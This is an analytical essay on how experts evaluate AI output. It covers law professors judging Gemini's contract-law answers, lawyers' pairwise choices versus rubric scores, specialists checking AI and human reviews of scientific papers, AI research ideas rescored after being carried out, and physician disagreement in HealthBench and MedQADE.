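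The study could have tested this, because the professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. In one of these, a buyer backs out of a $35,000 car purchase, and the dealer pays $500 to list the car at auction and sells it for $30,000. If the auction was a reasonable way to sell the car, the dealer can normally recover the $5,000 shortfall plus the $500 fee. The auction's winner then immediately resells the car for $40,000, which might suggest that the dealer lost nothing. A marker with an answer key could have counted how many AI and professor answers got this right, then checked whether the judges ever chose a wrong one. Without that check, nobody knows how often the judges accepted wrong answers.

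The two sides also did not put in comparable effort. A professor who writes for three minutes without looking anything up will leave things out. That is a fair picture of office hours, and it is what a school needs to know if it is deciding whether to offer students a tutor. It is poor evidence about whether Gemini or the professors know more contract law. (A lack of familiarity with the topics was not the main problem. Professors marked only 14 of their 153 answers as off their syllabus or in need of research, and the results barely changed when the researchers left those out.)

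Salinas and colleagues measured seven features of the text and used them to predict the judges' choices. Length was the strongest predictor, and the only one that significantly helped an answer win. Answers with a higher reading-ease score did worse, and so did answers with more questions and step-by-step support for the student. This is strange if the judges were rewarding good teaching. However, the reading-ease formula measures only word and sentence length, so correct legal terms may lower an answer's score.

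The AI answers won more often than these features predicted, and the researchers conclude that the content of the answers accounts for part of the advantage, which seems right. Nyarko's impression was that the AI answers were more complete and covered edge cases and exceptions to exceptions, while the professors tended to go straight to the point. Completeness is a merit if the exceptions are correct, but a judge has to check each one, and an answer that lists several looks expert even if some are wrong.

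### The standard that lawyers set for each other

The researchers respond to the complaint about correctness by saying that much of law has no answer key. Sarath Sanga, a co-author at Yale, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that "Two opposing arguments can both be good." On this view, lawyers should judge an answer by the standard they use for each other's arguments.

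German examination law applies a similar standard. Nagl (2026) explains in *SoK* that an examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently. Candidates can go to court, which decides for itself whether the examiner wrongly rejected a defensible answer, so one expert's opinion isn't final.

The reply is convincing for policy questions. It is much less convincing for the 24 questions with a clear answer, because someone could have written an answer key for those instead of relying on professional opinion.

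It also requires that the professors share a standard, rather than each having a private liking for AI prose. To test this, the researchers looked at pairs of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, that at least two judges had seen. The judges agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on recall of cases and statutes, and 65% on the other two types. The researchers compared these figures with the lowest agreement that Gemini's win rate permits. If two judges each choose Gemini 76% of the time, that minimum is 52%, which occurs when they never reject the same Gemini answer.

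This baseline is too low. Two judges who each chose Gemini 76% of the time at random would agree on 0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24 = 63.5% of pairs. Agreement on hypotheticals and doctrine was hardly better than chance. It was clearly better on policy questions, with a kappa of roughly 0.37, which is odd because those questions have the least settled answers.

Other parts of the study give better evidence that the judges shared a standard. A judge was more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's if the other judges also rated that colleague's work highly. The professors' win rates also ranged from 3% to 51%, which would be very unlikely if the judges had nothing in common. They probably shared a standard, but it may have included a preference for thoroughness that no one would defend as a test of legal understanding.

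The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that contracts professors would usually rather give a student Gemini's short answer than a colleague's quick one. The judges could not ask follow-up questions, so the study provides little evidence about whether Gemini would respond as competently to a student's objection. Nyarko does not advocate "wholesale adoption of AI tutors".

Salinas and colleagues extended the ranking to newer models by replacing the professors with Llama-4 Maverick, a model that agreed with the majority of professors about as often as the most typical professor did. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and human instructors last. The researchers acknowledge that AI judges tend to favour longer answers and those from their own model family, so the exact order is less reliable than the professors' choices.

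### Pairwise choices against rubrics

Nyarko's group also studied whether asking lawyers to choose between two pieces of work is a good method. The main alternative is to have them score each piece with a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 assignments typical of large law firms, such as summarising a credit agreement or outlining objections to a subpoena.

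They needed work of known quality, so they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work that was "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then judged the results. For each assignment, a lawyer either scored one piece from each level using a rubric that legal experts had written, or compared the same three pieces in pairs.

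| | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements that favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

A lawyer choosing at random would pick the higher level 50% of the time. The rank correlation is 1 if the pooled judgements put the three levels in the intended order and −1 if they reverse it. Random orders average 0.

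Individual lawyers chose the better piece only 66.9% of the time, but pooling their choices produced a nearly perfect ranking (0.908). About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each assignment. If each of them independently has a 67% chance of favouring the better piece, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. The 0.908 therefore reflects the pooled choices of many lawyers, so 66.9% is the relevant figure for someone who relies on a single lawyer.

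Pooling lawyers' scores did not fix the rubrics' problems, because if a rubric's criteria miss the difference between two pieces of work, every lawyer who applies them will miss it too. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria across levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. A criterion that awards a point for mentioning an exception gives the same point to a careful discussion and a careless one. The researchers also suggest that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one, and that experienced lawyers recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that they can't easily list in advance. Nyarko takes the result as a sign that quality in law may be more like quality in art than in science.

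A serious objection to this reading is that the researchers knew the quality of the work only in the sense that they knew what they had asked the model for. An experienced lawyer reviewed the method and found the differences realistic. But the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise. The prompts may also have left marks of style that a reader can notice without following the argument. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

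The most obvious sign of a higher-level piece was its length. It was longer than the lower-level piece in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a lawyer could have scored almost perfectly by always choosing the longer document. "Excellent" pieces were typically about twice as long as "intermediate" ones.

To see how much length mattered, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers for another 300 comparisons. They kept each "excellent" piece and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer. The lawyers had chosen the "excellent" piece 70.3% of the time before the change and chose it 43.7% of the time afterwards. On average, they now preferred work that the model had produced to a lower standard.

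Suppose that being longer helps a piece exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Let L be the effect of length in percentage points, and Q the effect of everything else:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. If the pieces had been equally long, the lawyers would have chosen the "excellent" one about 57% of the time. This weakens the claim that pairwise choice captures subtle qualities that rubrics miss. It doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis.

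The most senior lawyers' choices also give reason for doubt. Those with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level only 55.7% of the time, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this difference could be chance. They may also have disagreed with the prompt's description of excellent work, in which case it is unclear who was wrong.

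The law professors' answers varied in length by only dozens of words, so length probably mattered less there, although longer answers still tended to win.

Another drawback of pairwise choice is that it comes without reasons. Nagl argues that rubrics should remain the default for legal assessment because a candidate can see the standard, check how the examiner applied it and contest a particular point. Experts without shared criteria can also be very inconsistent. Nagl cites a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 markers graded each script without a points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale of 0 to 18.

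Some researchers combine rubrics with pairwise comparison. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote rubrics, a model used them to score answers to open-ended questions, and the researchers picked pairs of answers whose scores clearly differed. An annotator then checked each preference against the rubric. The rubric makes the preferences easier to explain, but they will tend to miss whatever it leaves out.

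### AI reviews of scientific papers

Before a journal publishes a paper, other scientists review it and list problems for the authors to fix. In a 2026 Harvard study, former journal editors and an AI judge preferred AI reviews to human ones. An editor who compares two reviews can see which is more thorough and specific, but has to check the manuscript to learn whether the criticisms are true. The AI judge's preference is weaker evidence than another editor's would be, because such judges have known biases.

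In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had specialists check reviewers' criticisms one by one. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals whose original manuscripts and reviews were public. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same manuscripts. They could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, excluding the publisher's sites. Each model could make up to five criticisms per paper.

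Forty-five scientists from matching subfields then spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. They decided whether each one was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on a three-level scale, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. After finishing a paper, they named its best and worst human reviewers and said which AI reviewers were at least as good overall.

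In one case, an AI reviewer claimed that a central calculation in a method for simulating molecules would break down when the stored molecular shapes became too similar. It quoted the manuscript, the line of code that did the calculation without any safeguard, and a warning in the software's documentation. It also reported that the code had crashed when run on such a case. To judge the criticism, a scientist had to know whether the problem would arise in practice, while an editor without that background could only note how well documented the complaint was.

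In the table below, a criticism "passed every test" if the scientist called it correct, gave it the top rating for significance and found the evidence sufficient.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed every test | Papers on which the whole review was at least as good as the best human's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
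| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% | 30.3% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% | – |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were nearly twice as likely to be wrong as the best human reviewer's (13.8% against 7.7%), but they were still more likely to pass every test because the correct ones were more often significant. How much the extra errors matter depends on who is reading. An author can dismiss a mistaken criticism in a few minutes, but an editor who can't tell that it is mistaken might reject a sound paper.

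The scientists rated the models less favourably overall than on individual criticisms. Criticisms from Claude and Gemini passed every test about as often as the best human's, but the scientists judged the models' reviews to be as good as the best human's on less than a third of the papers.

One likely reason is that the human reviews were longer. The best human reviewers' criticisms passed every test 544 times, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2's, counting both verdicts where two scientists rated the same paper. Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter bar for the models, but it may have raised the models' percentages by letting them leave out weaker points. The human reviewers had no limit and often included minor points. An author might reasonably prefer a review with five excellent criticisms out of ten to one with two or three out of four.

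The overall verdicts were also not blind, because the scientists had to know which reviewers were human to name the best one. Some may have marked the AI reviews down because they knew an AI had written them.

The scientists' verdicts on correctness are also fallible. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. Kappa was only 0.28, because both called most criticisms correct and would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this imbalance and comes out at 0.82. The specialists still disagreed about the correctness of roughly one criticism in seven, so the six-point gap between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewer is less certain than it looks.

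Checking individual criticisms also showed that different AI reviewers repeated each other far more than human reviewers did, which comparing one review with another would have missed. About 21% of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, against about 3% for two human reviewers. A single AI review added variety, since about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something that no human reviewer had, most of them correctly. A journal that replaced all three of its reviewers with models would lose much of that variety, and could end up with a worse panel even if its editor preferred the AI review every time. The models would criticize about 83% of the parts of the paper that had concerned the human reviewers, but would make only 46% of the human reviewers' actual criticisms.

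According to the scientists' comments, most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from a weak grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over many files, or treating small issues as serious. A specialist will recognise when a requested control experiment is unnecessary in the subfield, but an outsider will mistake the request for rigour.

These scientists could at least check each criticism against a finished paper. Reviewers of research proposals have no results to consult. When language researchers scored research ideas written by people and by a model, the scores changed after other researchers carried out the ideas.

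## Language researchers scoring ideas before and after carrying them out

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) tested whether a language model could propose research projects as good as those of professional researchers. The field was natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Every project had to be about prompting, that is, finding better ways to instruct a model without retraining it. Such projects are cheap, so other researchers could later carry them out to see whether the ideas worked.

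### Scores for the proposals

Forty-nine researchers each wrote a proposal on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or estimating how sure a model is of its answers. Each had ten days and received $300. An AI agent then wrote proposals on the same topics in the same proportions. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model far behind those of December 2026. The agent looked up related papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and discarded near-duplicates, leaving about 200. It ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and the study used the top ones. The study also tested a second set of 49 AI proposals, which Si had picked by hand from the agent's output.

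The researchers had a model rewrite every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it, and Si checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small trial, experts tried to tell the rewritten AI and human proposals apart and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

Seventy-nine researchers then wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10. The AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. This difference was statistically significant whether each review, each proposal or each reviewer counted as one data point. The AI proposals also scored higher for excitement, but this result was less reliable. They scored slightly lower for feasibility, which could be chance. Overall scores were close, at 4.85 for AI and 4.68 for human proposals, though Si's hand-picked set averaged 5.34.

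The human proposals were probably not their writers' best work. Most writers thought of the idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers agreed very little. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two groups and looked at the proposals that one group had ranked near the top or bottom. The other group placed them in the same half of the ranking 56.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and reviewers at a major AI conference in 2021 reached 66% on a similar measure. A single score therefore reveals little about a proposal, although averages over dozens of proposals can show a real difference.

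Novelty is especially hard to judge from a proposal, because the reviewer has to know that nobody has done the work before. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that AI research documents were copied and to look for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of the same agent and four that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The experts found serious copying in 12 of the 50, including two of the four published examples, and the researchers who had been copied confirmed it. One of those two examples, on estimating a model's uncertainty, matched an existing method step by step but called its "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". Its reviewers had given it an average overall score of 6.

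Gupta and Pruthi did not search human proposals in the same way, so nobody knows whether people would have done better. The original reviewers were not careless, since they linked to existing papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to argue that an idea was not new. They missed this one because the wording was unfamiliar and they were asked to score proposals, not search for sources.

### A hundred hours on each idea

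*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) had 43 other researchers carry out ideas from the first study. It randomly assigned each researcher an idea from topics they had said they preferred, without revealing whether a person or the agent had written it. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Random assignment prevented the researchers from choosing the ideas that looked best, and made it unlikely that the stronger researchers would all get the same kind of idea.

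The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a paper of at least four pages. They spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets or the models tested, but not the proposed method, and Si and colleagues reviewed every change. On average, the researchers made 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas. Si and colleagues dropped one idea from the study because it was so vague that the researcher would have had to invent the method.

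Fifty-eight reviewers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and their code. As a control, they also scored how faithfully each paper followed its original idea. Faithfulness averaged 6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. Careless implementation is therefore unlikely to explain why the AI ideas did worse.

The table gives the average scores for the 43 ideas before and after execution. The "effectiveness" score was a forecast before execution and a judgement of the experimental results afterwards.

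| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but this final difference is not significant when each idea counts once. If each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the difference is significant on every measure in the table except novelty, but four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but leaves open whether the human ideas were better. Neither group did well on the reviewers' scale, where 3 is a clear rejection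 from a major conference and 4 is still a rejection.

There is no sign that the first reviewers could pick out the ideas that would work, even though their average forecast of effectiveness for the human ideas was almost exactly right (4.83 against 4.78). Across individual ideas, the correlation between forecast and actual effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For overall scores, the correlations were 0.16 and −0.09 respectively. These figures are rough because there were so few ideas. The 95% confidence interval for the AI ideas' effectiveness correlation, for example, runs from about −0.25 to 0.54.

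### What the reviewers noticed afterwards

Many of the first reviewers had scored the proposals assuming they would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." After the idea was carried out, its overall score averaged 4.0. Nearly all the second reviewers discussed how well the method had performed, and they paid much more attention to experimental design. They pointed out that a method for making a model more empathetic hardly improved on simply asking it to be empathetic, and that a method for discarding irrelevant text was expensive to run.

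An AI idea called "Differential Confidence Mapping" illustrates the change. Language models are often too confident in wrong answers. The agent proposed giving a model pairs of related questions, such as the capital of France and the third-largest city in France, and asking which it was more confident of answering correctly. Many such comparisons would produce a map of the model's confidence across subjects, which could be used to correct the confidence it stated in new answers. The first reviewers gave the proposal 6.0 for novelty, 5.0 for expected effectiveness and 5.3 overall.

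The agent had described the comparisons in detail, with sample prompts, but for the correction itself its plan was to "develop a method". The researcher who carried out the idea had to supply a formula:

corrected confidence = stated confidence − e^(−αd)

Here d is the distance on the map between the new question and the nearest old one, and α is a constant that the researcher set by trial at about 1,000 to 1,100. With α at 1,100 and a distance of 0.01, the correction is e^(−11), or about 0.00002. The map therefore has almost no effect unless the new question is extremely close to an old one. The formula then lowers confidence the most, even though the map should be most informative at that distance.

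The results fit this. A final step adjusted the corrected scores to match how often the answers were right, and the simplest rival method made the same adjustment without any map. Both methods were 81.4% accurate, with nearly the same errors in confidence. The map helped separate reliable answers from unreliable ones when α was 1,100 (0.8 against 0.5 on a scale up to 1), but most of this advantage disappeared at 1,000. The second reviewers gave the paper 6.3 for novelty, 2.3 for effectiveness and 2.3 overall.

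Another researcher might have found a better formula, so the failure was not entirely the agent's fault. But the agent had left a gap at the step that everything else depended on. The first reviewers could have seen this gap, and it caused no problems until someone had to fill it.

Some ideas scored higher after they were carried out. A human proposal to combine several models so that they would act as if they had forgotten dangerous knowledge scored 4.0 for expected effectiveness and 7.0 for actual effectiveness.

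### Other explanations for the fall

Some of the fall may be regression towards the mean. Ideas that score unusually high partly by luck will tend to score lower the next time, even if nothing else changes. Nobody chose ideas for execution by their scores, but the 24 executed AI ideas happened to have averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, against about 5.5 for all the AI proposals. The 19 executed human ideas had averaged 4.83, against 5.10 for all the human proposals.

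If these differences were entirely luck, a second round of scoring would be expected to lower the AI ideas' effectiveness scores by about 0.5 points and raise the human ideas' scores by about 0.3. Together, these shifts account for 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the two groups' changes. Regression to the mean could therefore explain a bit over two-fifths of the effectiveness result. The remaining difference of about one point is less secure statistically than the published test suggests.

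The second set of reviewers may also have been stricter, and judging a paper differs from judging a proposal. These differences probably explain why even the human ideas lost 0.6 points overall. But stricter reviewing would have affected both groups of ideas, and the human ideas' scores barely changed on the other three measures.

The second reviewers may have recognised the AI ideas and marked them down. Nobody had rewritten the papers in a common style, and the agent's titles are distinctive. Gupta and Pruthi found that a simple program could tell AI proposals from human papers by their titles alone 94.2% of the time. The published copy of the confidence-mapping paper includes an acknowledgement that an AI agent generated the idea, but Si and colleagues describe the reviews as blind, so presumably the reviewers saw a version without the acknowledgement. The paper's high novelty score also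 suggests that they were not simply prejudiced against it.

Differences between the people who carried out the ideas are a less likely explanation. Those with AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 against 113), but they were more familiar with their topics and had typically published more papers. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished. One left because the idea was too vague, and the others gave personal reasons, though some may have found it easier to leave when a project was going badly.

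The permitted changes could have hurt the AI ideas too. Six of them called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. One of the six had impressed the first reviewers largely because native speakers of several languages would take part. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six ideas, and the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than those of the human ideas on every measure.

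### What carrying out an idea tests

A research proposal contains predictions, stated or not, about how things will behave. Someone who understands why models are overconfident, for example, should be better at predicting which remedies will help. Carrying out a proposal therefore tests its author's understanding, and good prose helps less on this test than in a review of the proposal. Reviewers also get closer to ground truth because they can look at experimental results instead of guessing. By this test, the first reviewers credited the AI with too much understanding, since they expected its ideas to be considerably more effective than they were.

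One failed idea is weak evidence of poor understanding, because competent researchers often have bad ideas. The human ideas averaged slightly below the score for mixed results. Carrying out an idea also doesn't show whether it was copied, since a reworded method works as well as the original.

The rule against changing the method was necessary for a fair comparison, but it made the test unlike ordinary research. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) points out that researchers revise their ideas as results come in, so the idea in a published paper is rarely the one they started with. The agent never saw any results, so the study tested how well it could plan in advance, but not how it would have responded when a plan failed.

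### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with newer models and human researchers carrying out the ideas. The closest follow-up, from the same group, is *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system that automatically programmed and ran ideas from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, then gave the models the results so they could try again. One task was to find a better way of training a small model to solve mathematics problems. Sonnet's best method raised the small model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from students in a Stanford graduate course (68.8%). On a second task, training a small language model as fast as possible, Opus cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

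With feedback and many attempts, these models could produce ideas that worked. The study did not have experts predict which ideas would work, so it can't show whether experts would still overrate AI proposals.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) did ask reviewers to predict how successful ideas would be. Eleven reviewers read 96 AI proposals and 96 research papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. The proposals came from six models, most of them small, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. Unlike the 2024 reviewers, these reviewers expected the AI ideas to do worse.

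Experts may have become more sceptical of well-written proposals, but the comparison favoured the humans. The papers came from researchers who had usually already seen their experiments work, whereas the human proposals of 2024 were as untested as the agent's. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, so many of them probably guessed correctly what they were reading. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we can't tell whether the lower forecasts were accurate or whether the reviewers had gone from crediting the AI with too much to crediting it with too little.

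## Physicians who disagree about the same medical answer

Two physicians give opposite verdicts on the same medical answer surprisingly often, even though they can draw on textbooks, guidelines and their own practice. They do agree more than the reviewers of research ideas, who agreed very little, perhaps because nobody yet knew which ideas would work.

### How often two physicians agree

OpenAI released the HealthBench test in 2025 to measure how well models handle conversations about health. According to National Law Review, 262 physicians from 26 specialties, who had practised in 60 countries, helped define its criteria and write its rubrics. Each conversation has its own rubric, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A criterion might require the answer to name the right drug and dose. The model GPT-4.1 then checks which criteria each answer meets.

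To check GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians apply 34 "consensus" criteria, which recur across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed the results in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 yes-or-no verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Exactly two physicians judged almost every case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

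The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but they would have agreed on about 65% by chance because they said "met" 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore only about 0.37. These rates imply that in 1,000 cases with two physicians, both accept the answer about 657 times, both reject it about 118 times, and they disagree 225 times. When one physician rejects an answer, a second therefore agrees only about half the time.

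If every criterion has a right answer, one of the two physicians is wrong whenever they disagree. At least 11% of the verdicts would then be wrong, and more if both physicians sometimes make the same mistake.

A model's overall score is much steadier than a single verdict because it averages over thousands of criteria, so many of the errors cancel out. The score is less informative near the top of the scale, where a second physician might dispute many of the remaining failures. OpenAI also found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Replacing a physician with GPT-4.1 therefore adds little extra disagreement, but this doesn't show that GPT-4.1 is right when physicians differ.

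### One answer and two reasonable verdicts

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of how such splits can arise. A patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic, and whether it would affect a baby if they got pregnant. GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered that Accutane is a form of vitamin A, not an antibiotic. It said the drug can cause severe birth defects, so patients must avoid pregnancy while taking it and need two forms of birth control and regular pregnancy tests. It also advised talking to a healthcare provider.

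Suppose two physicians have to decide whether this answer adequately communicates the risks. The first accepts it because it names the most serious risk and the main precautions. The second rejects it because it doesn't tell a patient who becomes pregnant to stop taking the drug immediately. An answer from another model, Llama 3.1 405B, included this instruction.

The physicians may have read the criterion differently. The criterion in the study's written guidance is whether an answer "details all potential consequences". GPT-4 mentioned "serious side effects" but named only birth defects, so its answer fails on a literal reading but may pass if "all" means all the consequences relevant to the question. Better wording could settle this, but wording seems to explain little of the disagreement in HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more about criteria with more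 evaluative language, but evaluative language and two measures of length together explained only about 1% of the variation.

The physicians may also have imagined different patients. The question doesn't say whether this person is already taking Accutane or might already be pregnant. If so, the missing instruction is the most important thing they need to hear. HealthBench has evidence on this because a separate group of physicians had labelled some of its conversations by type of uncertainty:

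| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing or ambiguous information | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference. One explanation is that the physicians were judging answers, not choosing treatments. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer describes the evidence as unsettled. When information is missing, physicians have to decide whether the model should have asked for it, and they may make different assumptions about it.

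Physicians can also disagree because practice differs between countries. The requirement for two forms of birth control is American. European guidance accepts one method if it is highly effective and does not depend on the user, such as an implant, so a European physician could reasonably call GPT-4's statement wrong. The HealthBench analysis did not measure how much disagreement came from differences between countries.

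Consistent differences in strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts, although people often first suggest that both physicians noticed the omission and one was stricter about it. Removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

Finally, the first physician may have overlooked the omission. Nobody can say how common this was in HealthBench, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that such inconsistency accounts for much of the 82% of variation in verdicts that neither the criterion nor the physician explains. Apart from the verdicts themselves, the best predictor of disagreement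 they found was missing information, which explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### Whole answers and single sentences

Researchers can change how much physicians disagree by changing what the physicians rate. Bologna and colleagues took 100 real patient questions, each with answers from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. They had three of six physicians rate each of the 300 answers, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence, for up to six sentences. The ratings covered correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks.

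The table shows agreement by Randolph's kappa, a relative of Cohen's. The ranges cover two ways of using the sentence ratings.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.29–0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.27–0.43 |

Relevance is hard to judge from one sentence. Another patient asked what causes ringworm, and GPT-4 ended its answer with a sentence about treatment. That sentence doesn't address the question, but few readers would object to it as part of the whole answer. Physicians agreed little on risks either way, probably because they had to think of what the answer left out.

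Bologna and colleagues recommend rating correctness by the sentence, because physicians can check one claim at a time. The gain in agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the high agreement on sentences partly reflects that the physicians called nearly all of them correct. Randolph's kappa doesn't adjust for this. It bases chance agreement only on the number of possible ratings, which was three for individual sentences, and not on how often raters use each one. If two raters each called a random 95% of sentences correct without reading them, their Randolph's kappa would be about 0.86, whereas their Cohen's kappa would be 0.

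Physicians' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 for correctness when raters judged each answer as a whole, but 0.99 when they judged it sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters marked the whole answers down for being short, but omissions could also explain the gap. Every sentence in GPT-4's answer about Accutane could be correct even though the answer leaves out the instruction to stop taking it, and a physician looking at one highlighted sentence has little reason to notice the omission.

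Rating sentences also took nearly twice as long, about 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Rating three sentences gave much the same results as rating six, at about half the cost.

### A single physician against a panel

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, removed most of the reasons for physicians to disagree. Their benchmark, MedQADE, uses 3,800 flashcard questions written for German medical students. Each is a sentence with one gap, which five models filled in December 2025. The physicians didn't have to imagine a patient, and they had a reference answer and instructions with worked examples. If the question asks for the vitamin needed for blood clotting, "vitamin K" and its chemical name are right, but "fat-soluble vitamins" is too vague.

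Ten physicians rated the answers to 200 of the questions. Philipp and colleagues compared the physicians in pairs, then compared each one with the majority verdict of the other nine.

| | Two physicians | One physician and the majority of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84.1% | 88.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.612 | 0.709 |
| PABAK | 0.682 | 0.766 |

Even under these conditions, two physicians disagreed on about one answer in six. A physician agreed with the panel's majority more often than with a single colleague because the majority filters out individual mistakes.

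However, random slips don't explain all the disagreement. If they did, the 84.1% agreement between pairs of physicians would mean that each physician slipped on about 9% of answers. A majority of nine would almost never slip, so a single physician would agree with it about 91% of the time. The actual figure was 88.3%, which suggests that some answers divided the panel for other reasons.

For the other 3,600 questions, MedQADE used only two physicians each, with a tenth physician to resolve disagreements. The tenth physician cast the deciding vote on 2,537 of the 18,000 answers, or about one in seven, so each of those labels depended on one person even though it may look like a panel's judgement.

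The physicians could also decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The agreement statistics exclude these answers, so they may overstate how well physicians would agree if they had to judge every answer.

### Why the statistics differ

The three rows of the MedQADE table describe the same verdicts. Unlike Cohen's kappa, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) does not account for how often raters use each label. For two labels, it is always calculated with a chance agreement of 50%, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus one.

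The choice of agreement statistic can change which set of verdicts looks more reliable. Physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that was usually wrong, and on 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B. PABAK is also higher for the small model's answers, at 0.783 compared with 0.659. Cohen's kappa is lower for the small model, at 0.618 compared with 0.656, because physicians who rejected most of its answers would often have agreed by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement.

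Raw agreement and PABAK are useful for estimating how often a second physician would change a verdict. Cohen's kappa is more useful for judging whether physicians can pick out the few answers that differ from the rest.

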